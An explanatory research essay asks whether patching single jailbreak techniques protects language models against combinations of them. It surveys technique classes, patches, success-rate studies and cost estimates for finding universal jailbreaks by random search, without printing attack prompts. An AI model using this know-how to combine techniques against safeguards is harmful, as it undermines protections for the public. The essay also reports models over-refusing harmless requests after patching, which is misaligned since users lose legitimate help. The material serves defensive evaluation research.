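# Does patching individual jailbreak techniques protect against their combinations?

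## Jailbreaks, patches and combinations

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok, learn from enormous amounts of text, and some of what they could explain would help a person build a weapon or break into a computer. Developers train the models to refuse such requests. A jailbreak is an input that someone writes to get a model to help anyway. People have found many reusable ways of altering a request so that the model complies. Each of these is called a technique, or in some papers a "primitive", "tactic" or "mutator".

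When a developer learns of a jailbreak technique, it usually issues a patch, a change to the model or its filters meant to stop that technique. An attacker can then try a combination, which applies two or more techniques to the same request at once, in sequence or across the turns of a conversation. Patches for the individual techniques may or may not stop the combination.

### How safety training produces refusals

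Models learn to refuse harmful requests late in training, after they have learned to predict text and picked up most of their knowledge. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of data for this stage. Demonstrations pair a harmful request with a harmless response, often a refusal, which the model learns to imitate. Preference comparisons pair the request with a harmless response and a harmful one, and label the harmless one as better. Reinforcement learning, or a simpler method with the same goal, then makes responses of the preferred kind more likely. Developers also include examples of ordinary helpful answers, since a model could otherwise satisfy the training by refusing everything.

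OpenAI has moved away from a simple choice between answering and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalizes unsafe output in proportion to its severity and credits help that stays within safe limits, so the model can partly answer a borderline question. Most jailbreak techniques disguise the request, and training that grades the output depends less, in principle, on recognizing the disguise.

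It is uncertain how deeply safety training changes a model. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) puts only a thin wrapper around abilities the model already has. They also cite a finding that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a response. If that is right, an input that gets the model to start complying has already bypassed much of the training.

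### Classes of technique

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) define a jailbreak formally in *SoK*, their survey of attacks and defences. The model is a function $M$ from prompts to responses. The attacker takes a harmful request $P$ that the model would refuse, applies a transformation $T$, and sends $T(P)$. The attack succeeds if a judge, human or automated, finds that the response $M(T(P))$ fulfils the intent of $P$. In this notation, applying technique $T_1$ and then $T_2$ gives the prompt $T_2(T_1(P))$.

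Six broad classes cover most of what attackers do:

- Framing places the request in a setting, such as a story or a research project, where it seems less dangerous.
- Role assignment asks the model to answer as a character whom the usual rules do not bind.
- Encoding rewrites the request in a form the model can still read, such as a cipher, altered characters or a less common language.
- Added instructions dictate how the model should respond, in ways that make a refusal less likely.
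- Gradual escalation starts with innocent questions and approaches the harmful one over several turns.
- Optimized text is a string, often gibberish to a human reader, that a search algorithm found by testing what raises the chance of compliance.

According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the hand-made jailbreak techniques exploit two weaknesses that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described in 2023. Role assignment and added instructions exploit "competing objectives" by making the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. Encodings exploit "mismatched generalization", which means that the model's general abilities extend to inputs that its safety training never covered.

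Researchers classify jailbreak techniques differently. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) puts role play and fictional framing in one family, while other taxonomies separate them, so one researcher may see a combination where another sees a single technique. Attackers often mix techniques. When Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 master's students attack a small Italian-English model and labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations by technique, most conversations needed more than one label.

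### Three ways to patch

A developer can fine-tune the model on examples of the attack, each paired with the response the model should have given. Adversarial training repeats this in a loop, in which the developer searches for inputs that jailbreak the model, trains on them and searches again. Shah and colleagues call it the basic defence against jailbreaks but say it is "not a silver bullet". It changes the model itself and adds little overhead per query, but Xu and colleagues point out that it must be repeated for every new model.

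A filter is a separate classifier that screens the user's input before the model answers, or the answer before the user sees it, so updating it does not change the model. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, for GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's internal activity and extended its filters to cover jailbreaks that automated attackers had found. NIST warns that attackers can target filters too, and that a filter may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards.

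The quickest patch is to change the system prompt, the text that a developer places ahead of every conversation. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes adding a refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks, both of which sharply reduced harmful answers. With its safeguards in place, Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful requests under jailbreak attack. For the later Grok 4.20, xAI (2026) reports rates of up to 2%, which it credits to safety training. The Grok 4 card gives a single figure for all user jailbreaks, so readers cannot tell how well any combination worked.

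Large developers use these methods in layers and keep a record of past attacks. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes regression testing, rerunning jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to confirm that they still fail. Such a test covers a combination only if someone has already found it and added it to the record.

### What adversarial training optimizes

The standard statement of adversarial training comes from work on image classifiers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated it as a minimum over a maximum, which can be written in two steps:

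$$W(\theta,x,y)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y),\qquad \min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[W(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

The attacker takes the first step and the developer takes the second. The input $x$ could be an image stored as a list of numbers, and $y$ is its correct label. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ from the set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes, for example all those that shift no pixel by more than a small amount. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model is on the altered input, given its parameters $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts. The worst-case loss $W$ is the largest loss that any change in $\mathcal{S}$ can cause. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average of $W$ over examples drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and the developer trains the model by searching for the $\theta$ that makes this average as small as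 possible.

For a language model, $x$ is a request and $y$ is the right response, which is a refusal if the request is harmful and an answer otherwise. Because a numerical perturbation $\delta$ can't be added to text, a transformed request $T(x)$ replaces $x+\delta$, and $\mathcal{S}$ becomes a set of allowed transformations.

If the loss is small for every change in $\mathcal{S}$, then no attack in $\mathcal{S}$ fools the model. The guarantee covers only attacks in $\mathcal{S}$. Mądry and colleagues meant $\mathcal{S}$ to be a broad class, and they contrasted their approach with defending against specific known attacks. Patching one technique at a time is much closer to the latter. A developer who has trained against techniques A and B separately has worked with a set that contains $A(x)$ and $B(x)$ but generally not the combination $B(A(x))$, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The model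 may still resist the combination, because networks often generalize beyond their training examples, but only a test can show whether it does.

Even inside $\mathcal{S}$, the guarantee is weaker for text than for images. It assumes that the developer can find the worst case. Mądry and colleagues had good evidence that a gradient-based search comes close to it for images. For text, the search runs over discrete words, and Shah and colleagues note that it is unclear how to check that a model has become robust. Even if the loss is low on the attacks a developer found, a worse attack of the same kind may exist.

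### Measuring whether a patch worked

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. With $N$ attempts, and $S_k$ equal to 1 if attempt $k$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, Xu and colleagues write it as

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} S_k$$

A developer can push this number to zero by making the model refuse everything. The second measure is therefore over-refusal, the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Suppose a developer tests two candidate patches on 100 harmful requests under attack and 100 harmless look-alikes, with these invented results:

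| | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 40 | 5 |
| Patch X | 8 | 9 |
| Patch Y | 1 | 85 |

Patch Y is better if judged only by attack success rate (1% versus 8%), but the patched model is nearly useless for innocent questions on sensitive subjects.

Real defences can also make models refuse harmless prompts. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a training defence on Llama2-7B cut the average success rate of six attacks from 14.2% to 2.2%, but also cut compliance with questions from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts written to look dangerous, from 72% to 30%. Compliance with ordinary instructions fell only from 99.3% to 96.6%, so a test using only those instructions would have missed most of the added refusals. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) found a similar pattern in diffusion language models, which generate text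 by refining a whole passage in steps. Two existing defences refused under 1% of ordinary reasoning, mathematics and coding tasks, but raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points.

A benchmark also needs to apply the same technique to harmless requests as to harmful ones. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, in plain text and under a character-substitution encoding. In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. Under the encoding, it refused 99% of both, while Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones. A benchmark with only harmful requests would rank Llama as the safer model, although its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful. The effect depends on both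 the model and the encoding. Under a second encoding, Llama refused 59% of the harmful requests and 41% of the harmless ones.

Another weakness of attack success rates is that the judge can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues reported refusals instead because their automated jailbreak judge flagged 61% to 70% of the responses to plain, harmless requests.

### Three claims about combinations

Discussions of combined jailbreaks often run together three claims that need different evidence.

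There are three separate claims about combining jailbreak techniques. The first is that techniques that are weak alone against a finished model are strong together. Anyone with access to the model can test this, and several groups have found combinations that work better than the techniques in them. The second claim, which is the subject of the title question, is that a model trained against techniques A and B separately, but never together, also resists the combination. The third is that training a model on some combinations is a remedy that also protects it against combinations that were not in its training.

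A combination of jailbreaks can succeed far more often than either technique alone on a patched model, even if the patches made the combination much less effective. Suppose that before any patch, technique A obtains harmful answers to 40 of 100 requests, technique B to 30, and the combination to 60. After the developer trains the model against A and against B, each succeeds on 2 requests and the combination on 25. The patches have cut the combination's success by more than half, but an outsider who tests only the patched model can't see that. They see the combination succeed more than ten times as often as either technique alone, and might conclude that the patches did nothing against it. They would draw the same conclusion if the combination still succeeded on 60 requests, and in that case they would be right.

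Outsiders also seldom know what a developer trained on. Technique A may fail alone because of a patch, or because the model could never decode the prompt. Results from finished models show that combinations are a threat, but give only indirect evidence on whether patches for individual techniques also protect against combinations.

Success in training on combinations also doesn't show whether patching individual techniques protects against their combinations. A model that resists technique A with D after training on A with B and C with D has had practice with combined attacks. A model patched against one technique at a time lacks that practice, so it could still fail against A with D.

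A direct test therefore needs a known training set that includes each technique but not the combination, and it must measure attack success before and after training. It must also apply the same combination to harmless requests, because otherwise a model that has learned to refuse any encoded request would pass. Such controls are rare even for single techniques. Zhang and colleagues searched XSTest and OR-Bench, the two widely used over-refusal benchmarks, and found no mention of encoding in either.

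## What happens when techniques are combined against finished models

Researchers can test combinations on a released model without knowing how its developer trained it. They compare the success rates of techniques used alone and together. The published results seem to disagree. Two groups found that techniques that usually fail alone became strong attacks when combined. Another group tried every ordered pair of twelve techniques and found that most pairs did no better than one of the two techniques alone.

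### Why single techniques succeed

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed the two explanations of jailbreaks that NIST later adopted, competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

An attack that exploits competing objectives sets a model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. If a prompt includes a harmless-looking instruction about the form of the answer, the model tends to obey, because its training penalized refusing harmless instructions. The answer then starts with words that refusals rarely follow in the model's training text, so the most likely continuation is the harmful content. To check that the wording of such instructions mattered, Wei and colleagues replaced them with near copies that lacked the crucial content. On GPT-4, the success rate of one technique fell from 22% to 6%. The rate of another fell from 25% to zero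 when they reversed its rules.

They trace this conflict to what the training optimizes. OpenAI's training method for InstructGPT, which it built on for GPT-4, rewards answers that people prefer but penalizes the model for moving far from its earlier behavior. Safety training therefore involves a tradeoff between making the model safe and preserving that behavior, and a larger model trained the same way would have the same tradeoff.

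Mismatched generalization, the gap between what a model can read and what its safety training covered, can widen as models improve. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand requests in one common encoding, giving harmful answers to 3% of them and unclear answers to 91%. GPT-4 could read the encoding and gave harmful answers to 34%. Because the weakness came with the ability to read the encoding, Wei and colleagues argue that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter can't recognize a message as harmful if it can't decode it.

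The two weaknesses need different repairs. Teaching a model to refuse requests in one more encoding extends its safety training to that encoding, but doesn't change the balance between following instructions and refusing. A combination of techniques can exploit both weaknesses in one prompt.

### Combinations beside their parts

Wei and colleagues tested 28 attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of spring 2023. They used 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's. They read each answer and labelled it a refusal, harmful and on topic, or unclear. Three of the attacks form a series in which each adds to the one before. The table gives the share of requests that got a harmful, on-topic answer, and lists the single techniques in the same order for both models.

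| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Three simple techniques, each alone | 22%, 25%, 34% | 0%, 16%, 38% |
| The three together | 56% | 66% |
| With a fourth technique | 69% | 84% |
| With a fifth technique | 94% | 81% |

The strongest combinations also worked on 317 further requests that the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks. The longest combination succeeded on 93% of these requests against GPT-4 and 87% against Claude.

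An attacker who has three techniques can try them one after another, so combining them is only a new threat if it works better than that. On Claude, the three techniques succeeded on 12, 5 and 0 of the 32 requests, so trying them in turn could have worked on 17 at most. The combination worked on 21, including at least four requests where each technique failed alone. On GPT-4, the techniques succeeded on 11, 8 and 7 requests, so trying them in turn could have worked on as many as 26. The combination worked on 18, so we can't tell from these totals whether it did better than trying the techniques in turn.

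Adding more techniques did not always help. The fifth technique never worked on Claude when used alone, and adding it to the other four lowered the number of successful requests from 27 to 26. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the combinations did not work, apparently because the model could not follow such complicated prompts. Wei and colleagues did not test the smaller groupings inside each combination, so it is unclear which techniques were responsible for the successes.

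The labels used by Wei and colleagues also leave out the quality of the answers. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) applied 17 jailbreak methods, some of them from Wei and colleagues, to four models and paid people to rate how fully each answer served the attacker. On a scale from 0 to 1, an automated judge that only searched for refusal phrases scored the answers 0.48 higher than people did. Many answers were not refusals but were still useless to an attacker, and the jailbreaks that got past safety training tended to make the models less competent. Wei and colleagues used a stricter test than a search for refusals, since an answer had to be harmful and on topic, but a vague answer could still count.

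Stronger models still seem to answer competently when jailbreak techniques are combined. A combination might be expected to damage answers more than a single technique, since it gives the model more to decode and more instructions to obey. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) covers 28 jailbreaks, from single mechanisms to combinations of several built by expert red-teamers, and finds that the loss of competence shrinks as models become more capable.

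### A jump from one category to five

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reports an even steeper rise on a newer model, gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. Combining three well-known elements raised the reported attack success rate from 14.3% with an individual method to 71.4%.

These percentages are based on very few observations. Shida and colleagues wrote ten requests in each of seven categories of harm, such as fraud and malware, but their results count categories, not requests. The single element succeeded in 1 of 7 categories (14.3%), and the full combination succeeded in 5 of 7 (71.4%). The researchers don't say how many of the ten requests had to succeed for a category to count.

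If the seven categories are treated as a random sample, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is roughly 0 to 58% for the single element and 29% to 96% for the combination. Comparing results within each category doesn't give much stronger evidence. If the category where the single element succeeded was also among the five where the combination did, then four categories changed from failure to success and none changed back. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all four would go the same way one time in eight.

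The comparison between the combination and its parts is also incomplete, because Shida and colleagues tested only one of the three elements alone. The three pairs succeeded in 2, 3 and 5 categories, and all three elements together succeeded in 5, so adding the third element to the best pair did not raise the count. Every pair includes at least one element that was not tested alone. One of those elements might have succeeded in five categories by itself, in which case the jump would come from that element rather than from combining techniques.

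Shida and colleagues attribute their result to overload, with each element adding to the model's workload until it has too little capacity left to reason about safety. They did not test this directly, for example by replacing an element with an equally demanding but harmless task. Their figures only partly support the explanation, since adding the third element to the best pair should have increased the load but did not make the attack more successful.

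Some independent evidence suggests that gpt-oss-20b resists familiar jailbreaks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the model gave safe answers to 96% to 98% of harmful requests containing a known jailbreak, depending on the category. If so, a combination that succeeds 71% of the time would be a serious failure of generalization. But OpenAI used different requests, jailbreaks and judges, and it counted individual answers, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly.

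A complete design would test every subset of the elements. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, did this for role-play prompts. They divided each prompt into a persona, a scenario and a closing set of instructions, and tested all eight ways of including or omitting the three parts. They kept the wording and order of the remaining parts the same, and paired every harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. Across three model families, they found that a part's effect depended on which other parts were present, and that a part with little effect alone could become influential when combined with others.

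That finding supports the general claim of Shida and colleagues better than their own data do. It also shows that a developer who tests techniques one at a time and patches the most successful may overlook one that matters only in combination with others.

### How often a pair beats both of its parts

Wei et al. and Shida et al. built a few combinations that they had reason to think would work. In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi et al. (2026) instead tested all 132 ordered pairs (12 × 11) of 12 simple techniques, which they call mutators. A language model carried out each technique by rewriting the request. They applied every pair to 520 harmful requests and sent the results to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model.

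Most of the techniques were weak alone. Their average success rate was 14.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 11.9% on DeepSeek and 7.0% on GPT-4 Turbo. The exception was a form of framing, which succeeded on 47% to 70% of requests, depending on the model.

A pair of techniques had to pass two tests to count as a success. The first, "completeness", requires that traces of both techniques remain in the final prompt. If the second rewrite has erased the first, the attacker has used only one technique. Automated classifiers judged this, and they agreed with human labels about 92% of the time on a set of 266 prompts.

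The second test is "validity", which requires that the pair succeed more often than either technique alone. With $\alpha$ for the attack success rate and $T_2\circ T_1$ for applying $T_1$ and then $T_2$, the condition is

$$\alpha(T_2\circ T_1) > \max\{\alpha(T_1),\ \alpha(T_2)\}$$

If two techniques succeed on 10% and 4% of requests when used alone, their combination is valid if it succeeds on 12% but not if it succeeds on 9%. An answer counted towards $\alpha$ only if one automated judge rated it unsafe and another rated it as fulfilling the original request.

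Between 5% and 14% of the 132 ordered pairs (about 7 to 18 pairs) passed both tests, depending on the model. No pair outperformed both of its component techniques on all three models.

For each model, Bugnot and colleagues set aside the pairs whose completeness fell below the median, about half of the total, because too few prompts remained to measure success reliably. The figures above count those pairs as failures. Among the pairs they compared with their component techniques, the share that succeeded was about twice as high, roughly 10% to 28%.

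They also measured a pair's success only on requests where both techniques had left traces, but measured single techniques on all 520. For DeepSeek, the median pair was measured on 134 requests, little more than a quarter of the full set. If those requests were easier or harder than the rest, the comparison is biased. The 520 requests, from a collection called AdvBench, also overlap. Souly and colleagues counted 24 that ask how to make a bomb.

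The validity test sets no minimum gain, so a pair would pass even if it beat the better of its two techniques by only a fraction of a percentage point. Some of the 7 to 18 successes may therefore be due to chance. Chance would also help explain why no pair succeeded on all three models, since a chance gain on one model need not recur on another. Bugnot and colleagues attribute the differences between models to each model's safety training. This is plausible, but the effect of training is hard to distinguish from chance without repeating the tests.

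Validity measures how two techniques interact, not how dangerous the result is. A pair that includes the strong framing technique could succeed on 40% of requests and still fail the test because framing alone did better. A pair of very weak techniques could pass with a success rate of 2%. So although most pairs failed, that doesn't mean most were harmless.

### How techniques interfere

Bugnot and colleagues learned as much from the combinations that failed as from those that succeeded. Techniques can interfere with each other for several reasons, only some of which should reassure a developer.

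One technique can undo another before the prompt reaches the target. When the first step scrambled the characters of a request, the second rewrite usually could not preserve both changes, and most such pairs had a completeness of zero. Techniques that changed a request's argument rather than its spelling survived a second rewrite much better. Much of this interference comes from the automatic procedure. A person writing a prompt by hand can apply each technique to a different part of it and check whether both are still there.

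A prompt can also become too complicated for the target to understand, as happened when Wei and colleagues tried their combinations on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Such a model is safe only because it can't understand the attack. The same combinations worked on the more capable GPT-4, so a combination that fails today for this reason may succeed against a successor even if the developer's safety training is no worse.

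Other pairs failed even though both techniques remained in the prompt. Bugnot and colleagues paired a weak technique that adds an instruction with four weak techniques that rewrite the text of the request. On average, both changes survived in 338 of the 520 prompts, but the attacks succeeded on only 0.76% of those.

The framing technique that worked so well alone generally did worse when the researchers applied another technique before it, and worse still when they applied one after it. The added technique may give the model a further sign that something is wrong with the request, but the researchers did not test this. If so, that would be real protection, since the model would be treating two suspicious features as stronger evidence than one. It would also be the opposite of the overload that Shida and colleagues propose, though both effects could exist for different techniques or different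 models.

### Rare successes can be enough

The studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest because they asked different questions. Wei and colleagues and Shida and colleagues asked whether a well-chosen combination can be strong, while Bugnot and colleagues asked how often an arbitrary pair works better than either technique alone. Most combinations can fail while a few succeed, and an attacker needs only one that works.

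At the rates Bugnot and colleagues measured, an attacker can find such a pair with little effort. If 7 of 132 pairs beat both their parts, trying different pairs at random gives a better than even chance of hitting one within 13 tries. If 18 do, 5 tries are enough. The pair doesn't need to work on every model, since most attackers can choose their target and test against it. For the same reason, a developer can't judge its exposure from the average success rate of many combinations. The success rate of the best few is more informative.

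An attacker can also change the attack to suit the request. Wei and colleagues estimated how well this works by counting a request as answered if any of their 28 attacks got the model to answer it. By that measure, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 each answered all 32 requests, although no single attack got either model to answer them all.

The models in all three studies are old or small. Bugnot and colleagues chose moderately guarded models so that differences between pairs would be visible. They also limited attacks to two steps and did not let the attacker learn from failures. An attacker who used longer chains and adapted to the model's replies might find more combinations that work, though newer safeguards might reduce the number.

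In a more recent test, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research organization FAR.AI collected 67 techniques that can be joined in more than 100 million valid ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random and had one experienced red-teamer specify another 500, then ran both sets against the flagship models of four companies in July 2026. A combination counted as a "universal jailbreak" if it obtained detailed harmful help on at least 75% of the requests in one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

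| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

On the two weaker models, most random combinations failed to reach the bar, as did most pairs in Bugnot and colleagues' experiment. The expert's combinations reached it at 12 and 26 times the random rate. The expert chose them from experience of which techniques tend to help, without tailoring them to any particular model. Timm and colleagues compared random combinations with and without each technique and found that several techniques the expert had left out made no difference or lowered the success rate. They also allowed at most one encoding or similar transformation per combination, because stacking these tends to produce prompts that a model can't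 read.

Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker with their tools but no expert help would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 by random search, and about $278 to find one for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Their experiment has a different gap from the earlier ones. They did not test each technique alone by the same standard, so we can't tell how many of the successful combinations were stronger than their best single technique. The results do show that random combinations can have a low success rate while chosen ones have a very high one, on the same model and in the same week.

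The zero success rates for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good evidence that a finished system can withstand a broad range of combinations, but some combinations may still work. With no successes in 1,000 random draws, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%. If the draws were representative, up to about 300,000 of the 100 million combinations could work. Timm and colleagues also excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which they expect to be more effective against the best-defended systems.

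### What the tested models had learned to resist

Wei and colleagues wrote that their results suggest that "targeted training is insufficient". They cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and they report that every role-play attack failed against it. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one other attack worked.

This is good evidence that a patch for one technique doesn't protect against others, but it is not evidence that patches for two techniques fail against their combination. The combinations that jailbroke Claude included a technique that succeeded on 38% of requests by itself, so at least one of their parts had no effective patch.

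The role-play attacks are more relevant to the question because they were also combinations, joining a role to detailed instructions and other techniques. Three of them succeeded against GPT-4 on 50% to 75% of the requests. If Anthropic did train Claude against role play, Claude's resistance seems to have carried over to prompts that combined role play with other techniques, which would be a point in favour of patching.

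Two details weaken it. First, Claude also refused a harmless question about a mythical creature when the question came inside these role-play prompts. It may have learned to reject the role-play prompts regardless of the request they contained, and that kind of over-refusal makes a patch look better than it is. Second, the claim that every role-play attack failed doesn't match the paper's own table of results, in which one succeeded on 3 of 32 requests (9%). That attack added a further technique to a role-play prompt that had failed on every request. We would expect this pattern if a combination could get past a patch, but 3 successes against none, on 32 requests, could easily be chance.

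The more recent results don't settle the question either. OpenAI says it trained gpt-oss-20b to be robust to jailbreaks, but its model card doesn't list the jailbreaks used, so we can't tell whether they included the elements that Shida and colleagues combined. Bugnot and colleagues knew just as little about how the three models they tested were trained, so they couldn't tell which of their weak techniques were weak because of a patch.

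Timm and colleagues compared two successive versions of one model, which comes closer to measuring the effect of a fix. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. This pattern suggests that SpaceXAI, the company behind both models, strengthened its defences around biology without making the model better at resisting combinations in general. Such a safeguard can stop a combination without any training on the individual techniques, but it protects only the subject it covers.

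None of the three studies that compared individual techniques with their combinations trained a model against the individual techniques and then tested it against the combinations. A researcher could do this with gpt-oss-20b, because its weights are public. Researchers have already run experiments like this on image classifiers.

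## Why resisting each attack need not mean resisting both

The experiments on image classifiers start with a precise definition of what the attacker may do. This matters because a classifier can resist an attacker who uses either of two techniques alone and still fail against one who uses both.

### Union and composition

Let $A(x)$ be the set of all inputs that an attacker can make from $x$ with technique A, and let $B(x)$ be the same for technique B. If A is role play, $A(x)$ contains the request $x$ inside every role play the attacker could write. An attacker limited to the union $U(x)$ picks one technique for each input. An attacker with access to the composition $C(x)$ applies A and then applies B to the result:

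$$U(x)=A(x)\cup B(x),\qquad C(x)=\bigcup_{z\in A(x)}B(z)$$

In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) define the two sets this way for images, with rotations and shifts as A and faint noise as B.

Suppose each technique may do nothing, so every input $z$ belongs to both $A(z)$ and $B(z)$. Then the composition $C(x)$ contains the union $U(x)$, because the attacker can reach anything in $A(x)$ by applying A and letting B do nothing, and anything in $B(x)$ by letting A do nothing. The worst case over $C(x)$ is therefore at least as bad as the worst case over $U(x)$, so a model that resists the composition also resists each attack alone. But a model that resists each attack alone may still fail against the composition, because $C(x)$ usually contains much more than $U(x)$, and separate patches for A and B cover only $U(x)$.

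If each technique must change its input, $C(x)$ contains only inputs that both techniques have altered, and these can be weaker attacks than A alone. This is how most of the pairs that Bugnot and colleagues tested could be no more effective than the stronger technique alone. Order also matters, because $C(x)$ includes A followed by B but not B followed by A.

### When both techniques reduce the same margin

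Suppose a model gives each request a refusal score and refuses if the score is above zero. A plainly worded harmful request scores 10, and techniques A and B each lower the score by 6.

| Attack | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 10 − 6 = 4 | Refuses |
| A and B at full strength | 10 − 6 − 6 = −2 | Complies |
| A and B at half strength | 10 − 3 − 3 = 4 | Refuses |

In general, if the margin is $m$ and the techniques remove $a$ and $b$, the model resists each technique alone when $m>\max(a,b)$ but resists the full combination only when $m>a+b$. Mixing the techniques at half strength does not help the attacker here, because it removes only the average of $a$ and $b$.

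The same model shows why two patches can differ against combinations. Suppose the margin was originally 5 and each technique removed 6, so either succeeded alone. One patch makes the language model more inclined to refuse, which raises the margin to 10. Another trains it to recognize each technique, so that each removes only 1. Both patches stop A and B when used alone. The combination still succeeds against the first patch, because 10 − 6 − 6 = −2, but fails against the second, because 5 − 1 − 1 = 3. A developer who tests only single techniques would measure an attack success rate of zero with either patch.

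### When each technique leaves a trace

Combining techniques can also help the defender. Suppose the model has two detectors, one for each technique, and refuses if either fires. Each detector catches 90% of the prompts that use its technique, so a prompt that uses only one technique escapes 10% of the time. A prompt that uses both escapes only $0.1\times0.1=1\%$ of the time, provided that both techniques remain as detectable as they are alone and the detectors miss independently.

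One technique may hide the traces of the other. If B is an encoding that hides all signs of A, the detector for A finds nothing, and the combination escapes 10% of the time, as often as B alone. If each technique partly hides the other, so that each detector catches only half of the combined prompts, 25% escape, more than with either technique alone.

The detectors may also tend to miss the same prompts. If each misses with probability $p$ and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, then

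$$\Pr(\text{both miss})=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

With $p=0.1$, a correlation of 0.3 raises the escape rate from 1% to 3.7%, and a correlation of 1 raises it to 10%. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about safety methods in general. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, they all fail together once in ten billion cases when independent, but once in ten when perfectly correlated.

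Assuming that detectors fail independently is risky. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a study by Knight and Leveson in which this assumption failed for multi-version programming, where separate teams write programs for the same job. It also cites a finding that language models from different vendors agree on most of the cases that both get wrong. Two detectors from different companies may therefore give less protection than multiplying their miss rates suggests.

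The correlation between safeguards' failures is hardest to measure for good detectors. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one safeguard blocked 96% of the attacked prompts sent to a weakly trained model. The few it missed provided almost no evidence about whether it failed on the same prompts as the other safeguards.

Detectors of this kind also cause over-refusal, since they would block 99% of harmless requests that used both techniques.

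Which of the two models applies depends on what the language model learned from the patch. If the techniques still weaken its refusals and the patch only gave it more margin, their effects can add up. If it learned to treat each technique as a warning sign, a second technique gives it another chance to detect the attack, unless the first technique hides the second. A real language model can do some of both, and the balance may differ between pairs of techniques. The attack success rate of each technique on its own isn't enough to determine which is happening.

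### Attacks that no single classifier can resist

Sometimes a model can't resist even the union of two attacks, where the attacker picks one of them for each input. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved this for an artificial task in which a classifier must predict whether a list of numbers has the label +1 or −1. One of the numbers usually equals the label. Each of the others is only slightly correlated with the label, but their sum predicts it reliably.

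They considered two kinds of noise. Faint noise, which researchers call $\ell_\infty$ noise, can change every number slightly. It can reverse all the weak clues but not the strong one. With concentrated noise, or $\ell_1$ noise, the total change is limited, but the attacker can apply it all to one number. It can reverse the strong clue but barely affects the sum of the weak ones.

The proof shows that the two attacks can make inputs with opposite labels look alike. Faint noise can reverse the weak clues in an input labelled +1, so that the strong clue points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. Concentrated noise can produce the same pattern in an input labelled −1 by reversing its strong clue. No classifier can tell the two cases apart, so gaining accuracy against one attack means losing it against the other. Its accuracies against the two attacks add up to 100%, which is no better than guessing.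 Tramèr and Boneh call such attacks mutually exclusive perturbations.

Resisting faint noise and resisting small movements of an image are nearly as incompatible, because a rotation or shift can hide the strong clue among the weak ones. In one setting with at least 200 weak clues and 49 possible positions for the strong one, one classifier can keep its error below 10% against noise and another can do so against movement, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% across the two attacks. In such a case, a patch for one attack weakens the model against the other, even if nobody combines them.

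### An attacker with one budget to divide

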